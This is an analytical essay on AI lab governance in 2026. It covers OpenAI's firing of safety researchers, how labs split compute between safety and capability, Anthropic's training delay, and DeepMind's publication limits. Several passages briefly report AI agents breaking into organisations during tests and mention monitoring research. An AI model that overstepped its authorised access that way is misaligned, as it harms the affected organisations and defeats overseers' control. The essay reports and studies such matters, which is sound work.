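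OpenAI's research leaders answered the next day in a note, which The Indian Express (2026) printed in full. They wrote that an investigation had found violations of clear policies on sensitive information, and "a significant breach of trust beyond what's outlined in the letter". They denied that the decision was related to raising safety concerns, and accepted the letter's main requests about auditors and monitoring. A spokeswoman later told the Journal that OpenAI had not approved the use of Signal, but that Signal was not the only reason for the dismissals. She also said that the company did not object to Wang's access to the inbox itself, which leaves it unclear what the company did object to.

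The podcast host Rob Wiblin thinks the official reasons were probably pretexts, because they were weak and differed from person to person even though OpenAI fired all three at once. This is reasonable grounds for suspicion, but an inquiry into one leak can easily find different breaches by different people, and a company might hold simultaneous meetings to stop employees from warning each other. The blogger thezvi, a strong critic of OpenAI, accepts in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* that the company may have legal and ethical reasons for keeping the details private. But OpenAI has asked the public to believe there was a serious breach without saying what it was.

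It remains unproved that any of the three passed on confidential information, or that OpenAI punished them for their views. All three deny passing on such information, and Greenblatt denies having been The Information's source. OpenAI had made similar accusations in April 2024, when it dismissed two researchers, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, for alleged leaks, according to Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks*. Aschenbrenner, who had been on the Superalignment team, says he was really dismissed for taking security concerns to the board. His case makes retaliation in 2026 somewhat easier to believe, but it is also disputed.

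The three feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal as an excuse to stop working with METR. OpenAI did not do so in the following weeks. Later in October it announced a pilot in which researchers from METR and Redwood had worked inside the company to assess its safety systems, though METR said OpenAI had redacted some of the findings it could share. Korbak said that former colleagues were now afraid to talk to outsiders or raise safety concerns. This is harder to judge, because he has an interest in saying so and frightened employees would be unlikely to confirm it in public.

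### Influence or absorption

Supporters of a merger expect safety researchers to gain influence by working alongside the people who train the models. An executive who runs both groups can also assign chips to a safety project without persuading a rival department, which the Superalignment team had found very hard to do.

Critics expect the safety work to lose its own budget, leader and agenda. A safety team's leader can insist on research that will not be useful for years. Once the researchers belong to other teams, managers with a launch date choose their tasks, which will tend to be about the next model. Longer projects can then stop without anyone cancelling them, because the people who would have done them are busy.

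These two readings predict different things that outsiders could, in principle, observe.

| Evidence | If safety gained influence | If safety was absorbed |
|---|---|---|
| Headcount | As many people as before still spend most of their time on safety | People drift into product work, and managers do not replace those who leave |
| Projects | The projects reach results under new managers | The projects stop without a result |
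| Papers | Researchers keep publishing, including findings that embarrass the company | Researchers publish less, or publish only convenient findings |
| Power over releases | Safety findings delay or stop launches | Executives launch models over the objections of safety staff |

The best headcount figures date from 2024. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left OpenAI that April, told Fortune (2024) that about 30 people had been working on the safety of AGI and that only about 16 remained in August. He described people "individually giving up", not a coordinated purge. Meanwhile, OpenAI had added nearly 1,000 employees in about a year, reaching 1,700, according to Obsolete's *End of an Era*. On these numbers, AGI safety staff fell from roughly 4 percent of the company to about 1 percent. But the safety figures are one former employee's estimate and leave out people who worked on the safety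 of existing products. They also predate the reorganisations that began in October 2024, so they don't measure the effects of those later mergers. The only public figure for 2026 seems to be the six or seven people in Mission Alignment.

The economists carried on as a group under Chatterji, and Scandinaro's new job continues part of what Preparedness did. AGI Readiness's policy work appears from the outside to have fared worse, because it passed to a team that soon disappeared too. Small policy teams may be especially easy to lose, because the engineers training a model have much more immediate use for someone who can test it for dangerous abilities than for someone who studies whether society is ready for it.

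OpenAI's safety researchers are still publishing. In their note on the dismissals, the research leaders pointed to papers on monitoring, tests that OpenAI had released for others to use, and the system card for Astra. It would be informative to see whether monitoring research continues at the same rate without Korbak and Balesni. However, Brundage and Cunningham both found it hard to publish, so even if papers keep appearing, they might leave out the findings that matter most for judging the company.

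Power over releases is probably the most important evidence of how much priority safety has, and none of the reorganisations formally removed that power. In September 2024 OpenAI gave a board committee the authority to delay a launch until safety concerns were resolved, Peters reported in The Verge. Under later agreements with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, OpenAI's directors may consider only the company's mission, not shareholders' financial interests, when they decide on safety, according to the campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026).

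But the committee relies on the company's leaders to brief it. A separate head of preparedness who thought a model was too dangerous could tell the directors so, even if the research division disagreed. An executive who runs both research and safety may settle that disagreement before the directors hear of it. In a September 2026 letter, the Office of Senator Blumenthal (2026) asked OpenAI when the committee had learned of the agents' break-ins and whether the company had rejected any of the committee's recommendations. A full answer would be better evidence of the safety staff's influence than the company's organisation chart.

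The best evidence for the favourable reading is OpenAI's decision at the end of September 2026 to scrap the planned launch of a model called GPT-6.1 Astra, citing safety concerns, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak Of Confidential Data*. By then safety had reported to research for more than two months, so the merger had evidently not prevented safety concerns from stopping a commercial product. But OpenAI made the decision after a summer of break-ins, while senators and reporters were watching and the company was moving compute towards safety. Only a similar decision in a quieter year, or an account of who argued for this one, would show that the safety staff had gained influence of their own.

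## How laboratories divide compute between safety and capability

Whoever divides a laboratory's chips affects how much safety research gets done, even if the company has never dissolved a team or broken a promise. That person may unintentionally give safety too little because its results are hard to see and rival laboratories may not wait.

### Rewarding visible results

In 1991 the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom studied workers who have several tasks, some easier to measure than others. If an employer pays more for results on the easily measured tasks, the worker shifts effort away from the rest. A teacher whose pay depends on test scores, for instance, has less reason to encourage curiosity. An employer who cares about all the tasks may do better to pay a flat salary, or to give the hard-to-measure tasks to somebody else.

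Capability research produces visible results, such as a higher benchmark score or a product that customers pay for. Safety research often succeeds when something bad doesn't happen, and it is hard to reward a manager for preventing an accident that might not have happened anyway.

Suppose a manager has 100 units of compute to divide between safety and capability research. One more unit brings a return of 10 − 0.1x when capability research already has x units, and 12 − 0.1y when safety research already has y units. Returns fall because researchers run the most useful experiments first. The total return is highest when one more unit would bring the same return in either area. If safety has y units, capability has 100 − y, so its marginal return is 10 − 0.1(100 − y), or 0.1y. Setting 0.1y equal to 12 − 0.1y gives safety 60 units.

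If the people who set the manager's bonus see only a quarter of safety's return, the manager compares 0.1y with a quarter of 12 − 0.1y, or 3 − 0.025y. These are equal at y = 24, so the manager gives safety 24 units.

| | Safety gets 60 units | Safety gets 24 units |
|---|---|---|
| Return from capability research | 320 | 471 |
| Return from safety research | 540 | 259 |
| Total return | 860 | 730 |
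| Return that the manager's bosses can see | 455 | 536 |

The company is 15 percent worse off with the second split, but the manager looks 18 percent better. Nobody in the example thinks safety matters less than before or has turned down a safety project on its merits.

These numbers are invented, so they are not evidence that real laboratories spend too little on safety. They suggest that the split can change when safety failures become more obvious. If the manager's bosses could see half of safety's return instead of a quarter, the manager would give safety 40 units, even though the value of the research would be the same.

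Holmström and Milgrom's idea of separating the jobs is relevant to OpenAI's decision to put research and safety under one executive. A separate head of safety would have nothing to gain by neglecting it. But someone above the two heads would still have to divide the chips between them, and would also be tempted to neglect safety unless rewarded differently.

### Competition between laboratories

A manager who sees the full value of safety may still cut it for fear of losing to a rival. Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled this in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), in which several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1, which is the probability that its AI does not cause a disaster if the team wins.

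In the model, safety slows a team down, so each team's score is its capability minus its safety level, s. The team with the highest score wins. Capability depends partly on luck and ranges from 0 to μ. A team values its own safe victory at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe victory at 1 − e, where e is the hostility between teams.

Suppose there are n teams, and none knows its own capability or its rivals'. Adding a little safety helps a team only if it wins, which happens one time in n. It also lowers the team's chance of winning, at a rate of 1/μ, and losing to a rival reduces the team's payoff by e × s. The gain and the loss balance when the safety level s equals μ/(ne). If that formula gives more than 1, the team chooses full safety.

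If μ = 1 and e = 1, where e = 1 means that teams consider a rival's victory as bad as a disaster, two teams will each choose a safety level of 0.5, and five teams will each choose 0.2. The chance of disaster rises from 50 to 80 percent when three more teams join, even though the newcomers are no more reckless than the others. Teams choose more safety when they are less hostile to each other. If e is 0.5, five teams choose 0.4 and two teams choose full safety.

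The model exaggerates the pressure in some respects, since it assumes that the winner takes everything and that safety never helps anyone win. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that competition can favour safety. When recruits tell him they chose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. He adds that this works best for the leading company, which gives Anthropic a safety argument for staying ahead in capability. The blogger thezvi objects in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic's approach pushes its rivals to race towards superintelligence too.

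Both effects are probably real. Recruits and customers can reward a safety practice they know about, such as a published test, but companies have disclosed so little about how they divide their compute that outsiders can't easily reward one for giving safety a larger share.

### What the companies disclosed in 2026

On 17 September 2026 Anthropic published an estimate that safety work took about 6 percent of its AI research and development compute between 13 and 20 July, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). AI-driven research and development took about 12 percent in the same period. Anthropic offered the figures as an example of how to track the pace of AI development, and suggested that reserving compute for safety could be one way to manage it.

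The 6 percent is a share of research compute, so it excludes the compute that serves customers. Gan reports, from Anthropic's stock-market filing, that paying customers accounted for at most 27 percent of the company's compute spending in the first half of 2026. The other 73 percent or more went to research, model development, internal use and free users. If research and development took 73 percent, safety would have received a little over 4 percent of the total, or nearly $400 million of the $8.9 billion spent in those six months. This estimate is rough because it applies one week's share to half a year and counts free users as research.

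One week's figure cannot show whether safety's share of compute at Anthropic is rising or falling. The company's quarterly spending on compute and infrastructure rose from $1.39 billion to $5.56 billion in the year to mid-2026. Safety spending would have quadrupled if its share had stayed at 6 percent, but would not have changed if its share had fallen from 24 percent to 6 percent. To show the trend, Anthropic would need to publish another estimate using the same definitions.

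Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, told MIT Technology Review that the company had moved 5 to 10 percent of its compute to safety. If accurate, this is good evidence of a shift towards safety, but it does not show what share safety had before or has now. A company would have moved 7 percent of its compute whether it raised safety's share from 1 to 8 percent or from 15 to 22 percent.

Chen's figure and Anthropic's also don't show that the two companies spend about the same. Gan cites an estimate that research and development took about half of OpenAI's compute spending in 2025. If that was still true, 5 to 10 percent of all its compute would equal 10 to 20 percent of its research compute. But OpenAI may have counted its safety monitoring, which is a running cost and not research.

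### One experiment, two labels

Even an honest company with complete records would have trouble stating what share of its compute goes to safety, because the same experiment can serve both safety and capability. For example, a set of hacking tasks used to measure how dangerous a model is can later be used to train a model to hack better.

Suppose a laboratory uses 4 percent of its research compute on experiments that serve only safety, 8 percent on experiments that serve both safety and capability, and 88 percent on capability alone. It could report three different safety shares for the same work: 4 percent if it counts the mixed experiments as capability research, 8 percent if it splits them evenly, and 12 percent if it counts them as safety research.

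The reported split between safety and capability compute depends on who labels the projects and what they stand to gain. A team whose project serves both purposes can accurately call it safety research or product work. The team has good reason to call it safety research if the company has reserved compute for safety, but may call it product work if product launches get priority for chips.

Anthropic's 6 percent figure is based on what Gan describes as "best-effort labels", and the company does not normally keep such accounts. Its filing describes its compute as a single pool, which it assesses "on a total basis rather than by individual workload". A single pool lets managers move chips quickly where they are needed, including to an urgent safety problem. But it leaves no routine record of how much compute went to safety research last year, so a fall could go unnoticed even inside the company.

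### Who should give up the compute?

A laboratory that wants to give safety research a larger share of its compute has to take it from customers or from capability research. Gan's model compares the two sources over a "takeoff period", which the companion paper *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) defines as starting when an AI system can fully automate software engineering and ending when one surpasses top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. At full speed, the period lasts 18 months.

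In the model, a regulator decides how the laboratory divides its compute to minimise the chance that humanity loses control of AI, within two limits. Customers may lose no more than a fixed amount of service, which in the main version is 11.5 percent of what they would otherwise get during the takeoff period. No stage of progress may be delayed by more than 12 months, in case a rival overtakes the laboratory.

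Gan divides the danger into two parts. One grows with every month that a powerful model is in use, and the other grows with each advance in capability, however quickly it happens. Their sum over the whole period is the total hazard H, and the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H). Safety research builds knowledge that reduces all future hazard. Half of the learning needs no dedicated compute, since researchers can learn from models already in use. The other half grows with the square root of the share of compute given to safety, so raising that share from 5 to 10 percent speeds up learning by only about a fifth.

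If a laboratory takes compute for safety research from serving customers, AI progresses on schedule and customers get less service. Taking it from capability research slows progress, which gives safety researchers longer to learn before each new level of capability arrives but also exposes people to the models at each level for longer. Customers also wait longer for better models and for the chips that become free when capability research is finished.

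| Policy | Capability | Safety | Customers | Probability of catastrophe | Longest delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 50% | 5% | 45% | 75% | None |
| Customers pay, constant shares | 50% | 14.8% | 35.2% | 57.7% | None |
| Customers pay, mostly early | 50% | Over a third at first, later 5% | The rest | 51.0% | None |
| Capability research pays, constant shares | 40.7% | 14.3% | 45% | 54.8% | 1.2 months |

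Customers lose the same amount of service under all the policies below full speed. The last row is based on the assumption that customers can use at most 45 percent of the compute, even after capability research ends. If they could use all the freed chips at once, they would lose much more from delay, and taking the compute from customers would be better. In the main version, the better choice changes when customers can use 63.5 percent of the compute after the takeoff period.

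Using compute for safety research early makes a large difference because the knowledge gained reduces nearly all the later danger. Customers also lose less when the laboratory takes some of their share early, because there is less compute and the models are less useful. On Gan's assumptions, a company that delivers most of its promised safety compute late, as the 2023 Superalignment pledge allowed OpenAI to do, reduces less of the danger and takes more from customers.

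Compute for extra safety work should also come from capability research if capability research already takes more than about 64 percent of the total, because cutting a large share by one point causes little delay. Gan applies this to Anthropic's accounts for 2026 and concludes that the company should make room for extra safety work by slowing capability research. This conclusion is reasonable but not certain, because the 73 percent in those accounts includes compute used by free users and by the company internally, so the true share for capability research could be below 64 percent.

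The probabilities are outputs of a scenario, not forecasts. Gan takes the 75 percent from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development. If the starting risk is 25 percent instead, early spending reduces it to about 14 percent, and the choice between customers and capability research does not change. That choice depends much more on how quickly extra service loses value to customers. If it loses value quickly, capability research should give up compute in every case. If it loses value slowly, customers should give up compute even when they could not use the freed chips.

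In the model, the laboratory has no aims of its own and obeys the regulator. The model therefore shows what a cautious regulator might order, but does not explain why a company might choose otherwise.

Gan also tests what happens when the regulator has to fix constant shares before knowing how well safety research works. In ten versions where safety research does not advance capability, the regulator's choice is within 0.15 percentage points of the best choice on the same list of options, at the 11.5 percent service limit. Not knowing whether safety research also speeds up capability matters more. If customers can use all the freed chips, this uncertainty can raise the probability of catastrophe by 5.9 percentage points compared with an informed choice. In this exercise, knowing in advance whether safety research is productive would not reduce that figure, but knowing whether it also advances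 capability would reduce it to zero.

### The announcements of 30 November 2026

On 30 November 2026 Anthropic announced that it had postponed the main training of its next leading model from November to January. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company had already moved dozens of technical employees to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, mostly from the teams that train models and run them for customers. More than 100 others were to follow, including some senior technical leaders. These are real sacrifices, because the delay is at least six weeks and the leading American companies are often only a few months apart.

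In Gan's terms, a training delay takes resources from capability research, not from serving customers. The announcement is still weaker evidence about compute than about staff. Chips that are not training the new model could run safety experiments, but they could also serve customers or test ideas for a later model. Some of the work also protects Anthropic's property. The company has built restricted computing clusters to make it harder for hackers to steal its models and methods. This helps safety too, since thieves could use a stolen model without its safeguards, but it is not research into new ways to reduce harm.

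Amodei said that neither an incident nor a credible concern about one had prompted the delay. His earlier position supports this account. He had argued for slowing down since September, when he wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that companies should improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing risks could keep up.

Other events in 2026 probably contributed to Anthropic's delay too. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during tests. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists similar disclosures by OpenAI, Meta and Google. Constantin reported in August that Anthropic saw no need to pause when OpenAI did, but by November it had decided to wait. The summer's break-ins may well have made the value of safety work easier for executives to see, as in the example of the manager,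 even if no single incident caused the delay.

Anthropic announced the delay eleven days after its stock-market debut on 19 November, which raised $81 billion. The company had reasons to look responsible, so the delay can also be read as public relations. But it was an expensive way to improve the company's image, especially when its value had already fallen from $2 trillion on its first day to about $1.3 trillion, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

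An earlier exchange between Amodei and the critic Nathan Calvin shows how hard it is to judge Anthropic's priorities from its actions. Calvin listed choices that favoured capability, including deals for $500 billion of compute, heavy spending on speeding up AI research, and a revised safety policy that dropped earlier commitments to slow down or stop. Amodei answered with choices that had cost the company money, according to thezvi. For example, it had its most powerful class of models in February 2026 but did not release them generally until June, when it had better safeguards against hacking. Both lists can be accurate, but they would be easier to weigh if Anthropic published how its split of compute between safety and capability changed over the same period.

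Anthropic's new measures may not last. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that Amodei presented them as experiments, not permanent commitments. Anthropic will wait 14 days before it uses a newly trained model to help develop later ones, and Amodei said this delay could grow longer. He wants the law to require an initial wait of 60 to 90 days for a much more capable model. He may be right that a company can't wait that long alone without losing to its rivals, which is the problem in the race model. It would be a good sign if most of the reassigned staff were still working on safety a year later.

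OpenAI published *People must remain in control of the future*, an essay by Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, a few hours after Amodei's. It proposes limits on how far superintelligence may exceed human abilities, and says companies should show that they have adequate safeguards before they pass each new threshold. It announces no transfer of compute or staff to safety. As evidence of OpenAI's priorities, it cites the company's September pause in training and testing its most capable models, "at a real competitive cost". Unlike Anthropic's delay, that pause followed a series of security incidents, as TechCrunch's account in InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) shows.

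Altman and Brockman complain, fairly, that OpenAI has to make such decisions without knowing whether other laboratories follow comparable standards. When OpenAI slowed its training in August, PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* contrasted it with Meta, which was pressing ahead. But outsiders can't check OpenAI's proposed measure of progress either. This measure, perplexity, reflects how well a model predicts the next word of a text. OpenAI calculates it with internal code, and its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, admits that the figures are hard to compare between laboratories, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*. The essay also does not specify who would verify the limits or what would happen to a company that broke them.

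Publishing perplexity might increase the pressure to cut safety. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, the danger rises as teams learn more about their own and each other's capabilities, partly because a team that knows a rival is close behind has more reason to take risks. Publishing how much each company spends on safety could have a better effect, since companies could then agree to match each other's spending.

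Anthropic has let outside evaluators work inside the company, and they may be able to confirm when training starts and what the reassigned staff are doing. Thezvi doubts that they have the full employee-like access Anthropic promised, because the company also wants to protect its trade secrets. Even limited access could confirm a date, but checking a share of compute would require proper accounts.

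### Published accounts of compute

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 17 November 2026) proposes a way for companies to account for their compute use. A company would log every job that runs on its chips, recording the hours used, the type of chip, the person responsible and, for research, the code and data. It would convert the hours on different chips into a common unit. People and AI systems would then sort the jobs into categories. The company would publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks, and an outside auditor would check them.

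Dean and Larsen count any work that advances capability as capability research, even if it also improves safety. Under this rule, the imaginary laboratory with 4 units of pure safety research and 8 units of mixed research would have to report 4 percent as safety research. The rule removes the temptation to relabel capability research as safety research, but a company under pressure to shrink its capability share might cancel a mixed project that had made its models much safer.

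In an example disclosure, a company uses 64 percent of its compute for capability research, 19 percent for serving customers, and 4 percent for systems that check for misuse. Another 2 percent serves customers but also produces training data for new models. Research that does not advance capability gets 4 percent, and the remaining 7 percent is idle. Under the proposed slowdown, the combined share for capability research and producing training data would fall from 66 to 20 percent, and serving customers would get 51 percent.

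They argue that a determined company could cheat the basic version, but that extra auditing could limit the error to about 6 percent. An error of that size would hardly matter in checking a fall from 66 to 20 percent, which is the purpose of their plan, but it would matter a lot in measuring the safety share. If they mean 6 percent of total compute, the error would be larger than the 4 percent that goes to all research outside capability.

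Two of the loopholes that most worry Dean and Larsen are leaving compute out of the accounts and recording capability work under another name. A company could exploit either without anyone telling an outright lie. Executives could also deceive the auditor, or employees could hide projects from the executives. Dean and Larsen want companies to state that they are not using these loopholes in documents that carry legal penalties for false statements, such as their financial reports. They suggest starting with the safety frameworks that California's law on advanced AI, SB 53, already requires. The accord that six AI and chip companies signed at the White House in September does not fill the gap because, as Gan observes, it sets no amount of compute for safety research.

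The most useful part of the plan for judging safety research may be a short list accompanying the percentages. Each company would describe about 30 projects from outside capability research, picked at random, with larger projects more likely to be picked. If a tenth of the compute in that category went to disguised capability work, the list would have about a 96 percent chance of including at least one such project. Outside researchers could recognise it only if the descriptions were honest and detailed enough. They would also learn how much of the category was safety research, since research can fail to advance capability without making anything safer.

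## Google DeepMind's rules on publishing research

Researchers at Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, need the company's permission to publish. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that this permission had become harder to get. Nearly all the public evidence for the change comes from current and former staff whom the newspaper did not name.

### What a paper has to pass

Seven current and former DeepMind scientists described stricter vetting and more bureaucracy, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). They said the company wanted to protect its edge in AI.

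Only parts of the procedure are public. DeepMind researchers need several approvals before publishing, according to *Google’s DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge* (2025). ITdaily's *Gemini Above All* reports that papers with information that might interest competitors go through a stricter review, and that some staff said they could not publish at all. DeepMind can also hold a paper for six months if it is about generative AI (systems that produce text, images or other material) and the company considers it strategically sensitive, according to Nolan's *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (2026).

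It is not publicly known who gives the approvals, what makes a paper strategic, or when the six-month embargo begins. Suppose a paper spends four months in review. It would appear six months after the researchers finished if the embargo started that day, but ten months after if it started at the last approval. By then, Google may have replaced the model that the researchers tested.

The approvals may keep more research private than the embargo does, because a paper stays unpublished unless reviewers approve it. One busy or nervous reviewer can shelve a paper by not answering.

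According to Nolan, DeepMind said at the time that it remained committed to publishing and was updating its policies to preserve its teams' ability to contribute to the wider research community. This general assurance does not contradict anything the scientists described.

### The blocked ChatGPT paper

The scientists also said that DeepMind had held back work in which Google's models performed worse than others, according to Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*. They said it had also held back research on weaknesses in OpenAI's models, including a paper about ChatGPT.

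If Google DeepMind had only wanted to make its Gemini models look good, it would have had good reason to publish the ChatGPT paper. But it may have feared that the paper would look like an attack on OpenAI, and that OpenAI would reply in kind. It may also have thought that the paper would teach people to exploit the weakness.

Google's side replied by pointing to responsible disclosure, in which a researcher who finds a flaw tells the product's maker privately, gives it time to fix the problem, and then publishes. This is a sensible custom in computer security, and it would fully justify a delay if OpenAI was still working on a fix. But a company can follow this practice and still block one paper for a different reason. To judge this case, outsiders would need to know whether DeepMind reported the weakness to OpenAI and whether it let the researchers publish afterwards. They can't check either,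 because they don't know which paper it was.

Responsible disclosure explains even less well why DeepMind would hold back work on Gemini. Google makes Gemini, so it decides both how long it takes to fix a flaw and when the researchers may publish. If Google cannot fix the flaw, or does not try very hard, publication can be delayed indefinitely. A six-month embargo on strategic papers differs from responsible disclosure because its length does not depend on whether a flaw has been fixed.

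### Safety research or trade secrets?

The reported rules do not mention safety research. They apply to generative AI and to information that competitors could use, a description that fits a faster way to train a model better than it fits most safety papers. An early outside critic, Anita Schjøll Abildgaard, who runs the Norwegian start-up Iris.ai, told The Next Web that she was worried about science in general. She doubted that DeepMind would now release something like AlphaFold, its system for predicting the shapes of proteins, as readily as before.

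A rule about commercial secrets can still affect safety research more than other work. Capability researchers mostly report that a model has become better at something, which is good publicity even if they leave out the method. Safety researchers often report that a model can be made to misbehave, and they cannot leave that out and still have a paper. Interpretability researchers may also have to describe the inside of a model whose design the company wants to keep secret.

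The work on weaker performance could include research on safety failures, but it could also mean lower scores on ordinary tests of ability. The available accounts therefore suggest only that DeepMind tightened its rules for commercial reasons and that the rules probably restricted some safety research. Showing that DeepMind treated safety research worse would require comparing how often it delayed or refused safety papers and other papers of similar commercial value. Google could make that comparison from its own review records, but it has not published one.

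### Google's reasons

Google has a better commercial argument for secrecy than most companies. Its researchers developed and published the transformer, the design behind most of today's AI models. As Sherwood News points out, the company was then slow to profit from it, while OpenAI used it to build ChatGPT. Mora's *A Google Innovation Was Crucial for the GPT Models* presents the new policy as an attempt to stop this from happening again.

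Secrecy about capability research may make AI safer. If DeepMind delays a paper on a better training method by six months, its rivals may take longer to build more powerful models, which would give safety researchers a little more time. This argument doesn't apply to safety research, because delaying a paper on how to detect a deceptive model leaves other laboratories without a method they could have used.

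Google can also point out that it still publishes safety research. On 4 April 2025, three days after the Financial Times story, Fortune (2025) covered a DeepMind position paper that warned about the risks of AGI and treated it as something that could arrive soon. DeepMind's safety researchers had also recently published a disappointing result about one of their own interpretability methods. These publications show that DeepMind does not have a general ban on publishing bad news. However, neither reported that Gemini was less safe than a competitor's model, which is the kind of finding the company would be most tempted to withhold.

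Google's handling of one safety report is harder to defend as protecting users. In spring 2025 it released a public preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro, but it did not publish a model card, a document that describes a model and its tests, until three weeks later. In August, according to Fortune (2025), British lawmakers accused the company of "a troubling breach of trust", because it had promised at an international summit to report on the safety of its models. They complained that the six-page card lacked substantive detail about outside tests, and that Google would not confirm whether government bodies such as Britain's AI Security Institute had taken part. A DeepMind spokesperson defended the company's conduct.

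Model cards are not research papers, and there is no evidence that the publication review caused this delay. A laboratory can sometimes protect users by fixing a flaw before describing it in a paper. That reason for waiting did not apply here, because users had already had the model for three weeks when the laboratory told them how it did in safety tests.

### Papers that nobody writes

A publication rule can change which research people do, as well as hide the results. The company can still use unpublished results to improve its models, but scientists build their careers on published papers, which other employers can read, so an unpublished result helps them much less.

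A hypothetical DeepMind researcher is choosing between two projects. Publishing a paper on a weakness in Gemini would be worth 10 points to her career, and publishing one on a harmless theoretical question would be worth 6. Under the old rules, each paper has a 90 percent chance of approval, so the projects have expected values of 9 and 5.4 points, and she studies Gemini. Under the new rules, the Gemini paper's chance of approval drops to 40 percent. Its expected value falls to 4 points, so she chooses the theoretical question.

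Nobody has blocked a paper in this example. If all her colleagues reason the same way, the company can truthfully say it has refused no papers about Gemini's weaknesses, because nobody has submitted one. The reviewers may not know they have had this effect. Kempner's interviews with American scientists suggest how this self-censorship could spread, since many of them had learned what to avoid from a colleague's bad experience.

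The company could undo much of the damage by rewarding unpublished work. If the researcher's managers gave her half the usual credit for a Gemini result she was not allowed to publish, the project would be worth 7 points (4 for the chance of publication and 3 for the chance of internal credit), and she would choose it again. Google can certainly afford this. But the credit would be worth less to someone who expects to move to a university or a nonprofit, because nobody there could read the work.

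A researcher could also leave Google DeepMind. If many who care about publishing leave, those who remain will tend to mind the publishing rules less, and the company will hear fewer objections.

### The departures

Zeki Data, a British company that tracks the careers of AI researchers and engineers, published figures in August 2026 that are consistent with this account. In the second quarter of 2023, about 12 people joined DeepMind's research and advanced engineering staff for every one who left, but by the third quarter of 2026 only about two did. DeepMind's share of such hires in Europe, the Middle East and Africa fell from 49 percent in 2022–23 to 18.6 percent in 2025–26. Of the people who left in the last 12 months, 25 percent went to Anthropic, 21 percent to Meta and 14 percent to OpenAI.

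Tom Hurd, Zeki's founder, told Nolan that the decline coincided with the tighter publication rules. His researchers think the rules may have made DeepMind less attractive to people who want to do research. This is plausible, but the figures are weak evidence for it.

The ratio of arrivals to departures can fall because hiring slows, even if no more people leave. If DeepMind hired 120 people and lost 10 in the first of those quarters, the ratio would drop to two if it later hired 120 and lost 60, or if it hired 20 and lost 10. The initial ratio of 12 to one may also have been unusually high. Google finished combining DeepMind with its other AI research in April 2023, the first month of that quarter. If Zeki counted people who transferred from elsewhere in Google as arrivals, the merger would have raised the ratio above its normal level.

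The publicly reported figures also cover only the start and end of a period of more than three years. Quarterly figures would show whether the ratio had dropped before the rules changed. If it had, the rules could not have started the decline.

It is unclear whether the embargo on generative AI papers is driving out specialists in that field. Zeki found that 19.2 percent of those who left DeepMind in the past year worked on language models and models that combine text with images or sound, compared with 15.6 percent of those who joined. Nolan calls this a net loss, but if about two people joined for each one who left, DeepMind hired about 31 of these specialists for every 19 it lost. Rivals are also recruiting hardest in this field, which could explain some of the departures. Thirteen of the 29 people who wrote the AlphaFold2 paper have left too, though their work on proteins has little to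 do with Gemini.

Zeki compiled its data from public information on 20,900 people at ten companies. It did not ask them why they moved, and the published figures do not separate safety researchers from the rest.

In *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* (Nolan, 2026), current and former employees give other reasons for staff departures, citing generous offers from rivals, the chance to own shares in a company about to list on the stock market, frustration at falling behind, and exhaustion. One engineer had been working 60-hour weeks for a long time. Publication rules do not come up. A Google spokesperson replied that people in the industry change jobs regularly.

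Several safety researchers who left DeepMind in 2026 publicly explained why, and none gave publishing as a reason. Alex Turner resigned after Google agreed to let the Pentagon use its models on classified networks. *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit* (Turner, 2026) describes his months of trying to prevent the deal, including a 25-page proposal for limits on how the military could use the models. Josh Engels, who worked on AGI safety, said he had enjoyed the job but left for METR because the stakes were so high, according to *Google DeepMind researcher quits, says AI may cause 'immense harm'* (Raj). He had turned down Anthropic and OpenAI, so he is unlikely to have left for valuable shares. *‘AI can kill us all’* (DNA India, 2026) reports that his colleague Bilal Chughtai also left because he was concerned about the speed of AI development.

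These statements are better evidence of motives than Zeki's ratios, but three people are a small sample, and people who resign over a major public issue are more likely to announce why than people who are tired of waiting for approvals. The best evidence linking publishing to departures is perhaps from a former DeepMind engineer, who told Nolan that people who joined before 2023 expected a research laboratory, "and suddenly they were asked to build products for Google". This is mainly a complaint about the work, and the publication rules are at most part of it.

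### The responsibility team

In August 2026, news outlets reported that Google would move a team of about 90 people from DeepMind to its global affairs division, which handles public policy and government relations. According to Darth Sahara (2026), in *Google выводит команду по оценке рисков ИИ из DeepMind*, the team assesses the risks of Gemini, including whether it could help someone make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. The transfer was part of a wider reorganisation in early September.

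DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026) reports that some people inside Google worried the safety team would become less independent and less able to find risks in new models. Unlike OpenAI, which had put its safety staff under a research executive that summer, Google moved its team away from the people who train the models. This could in principle give the team more freedom to object to a launch.

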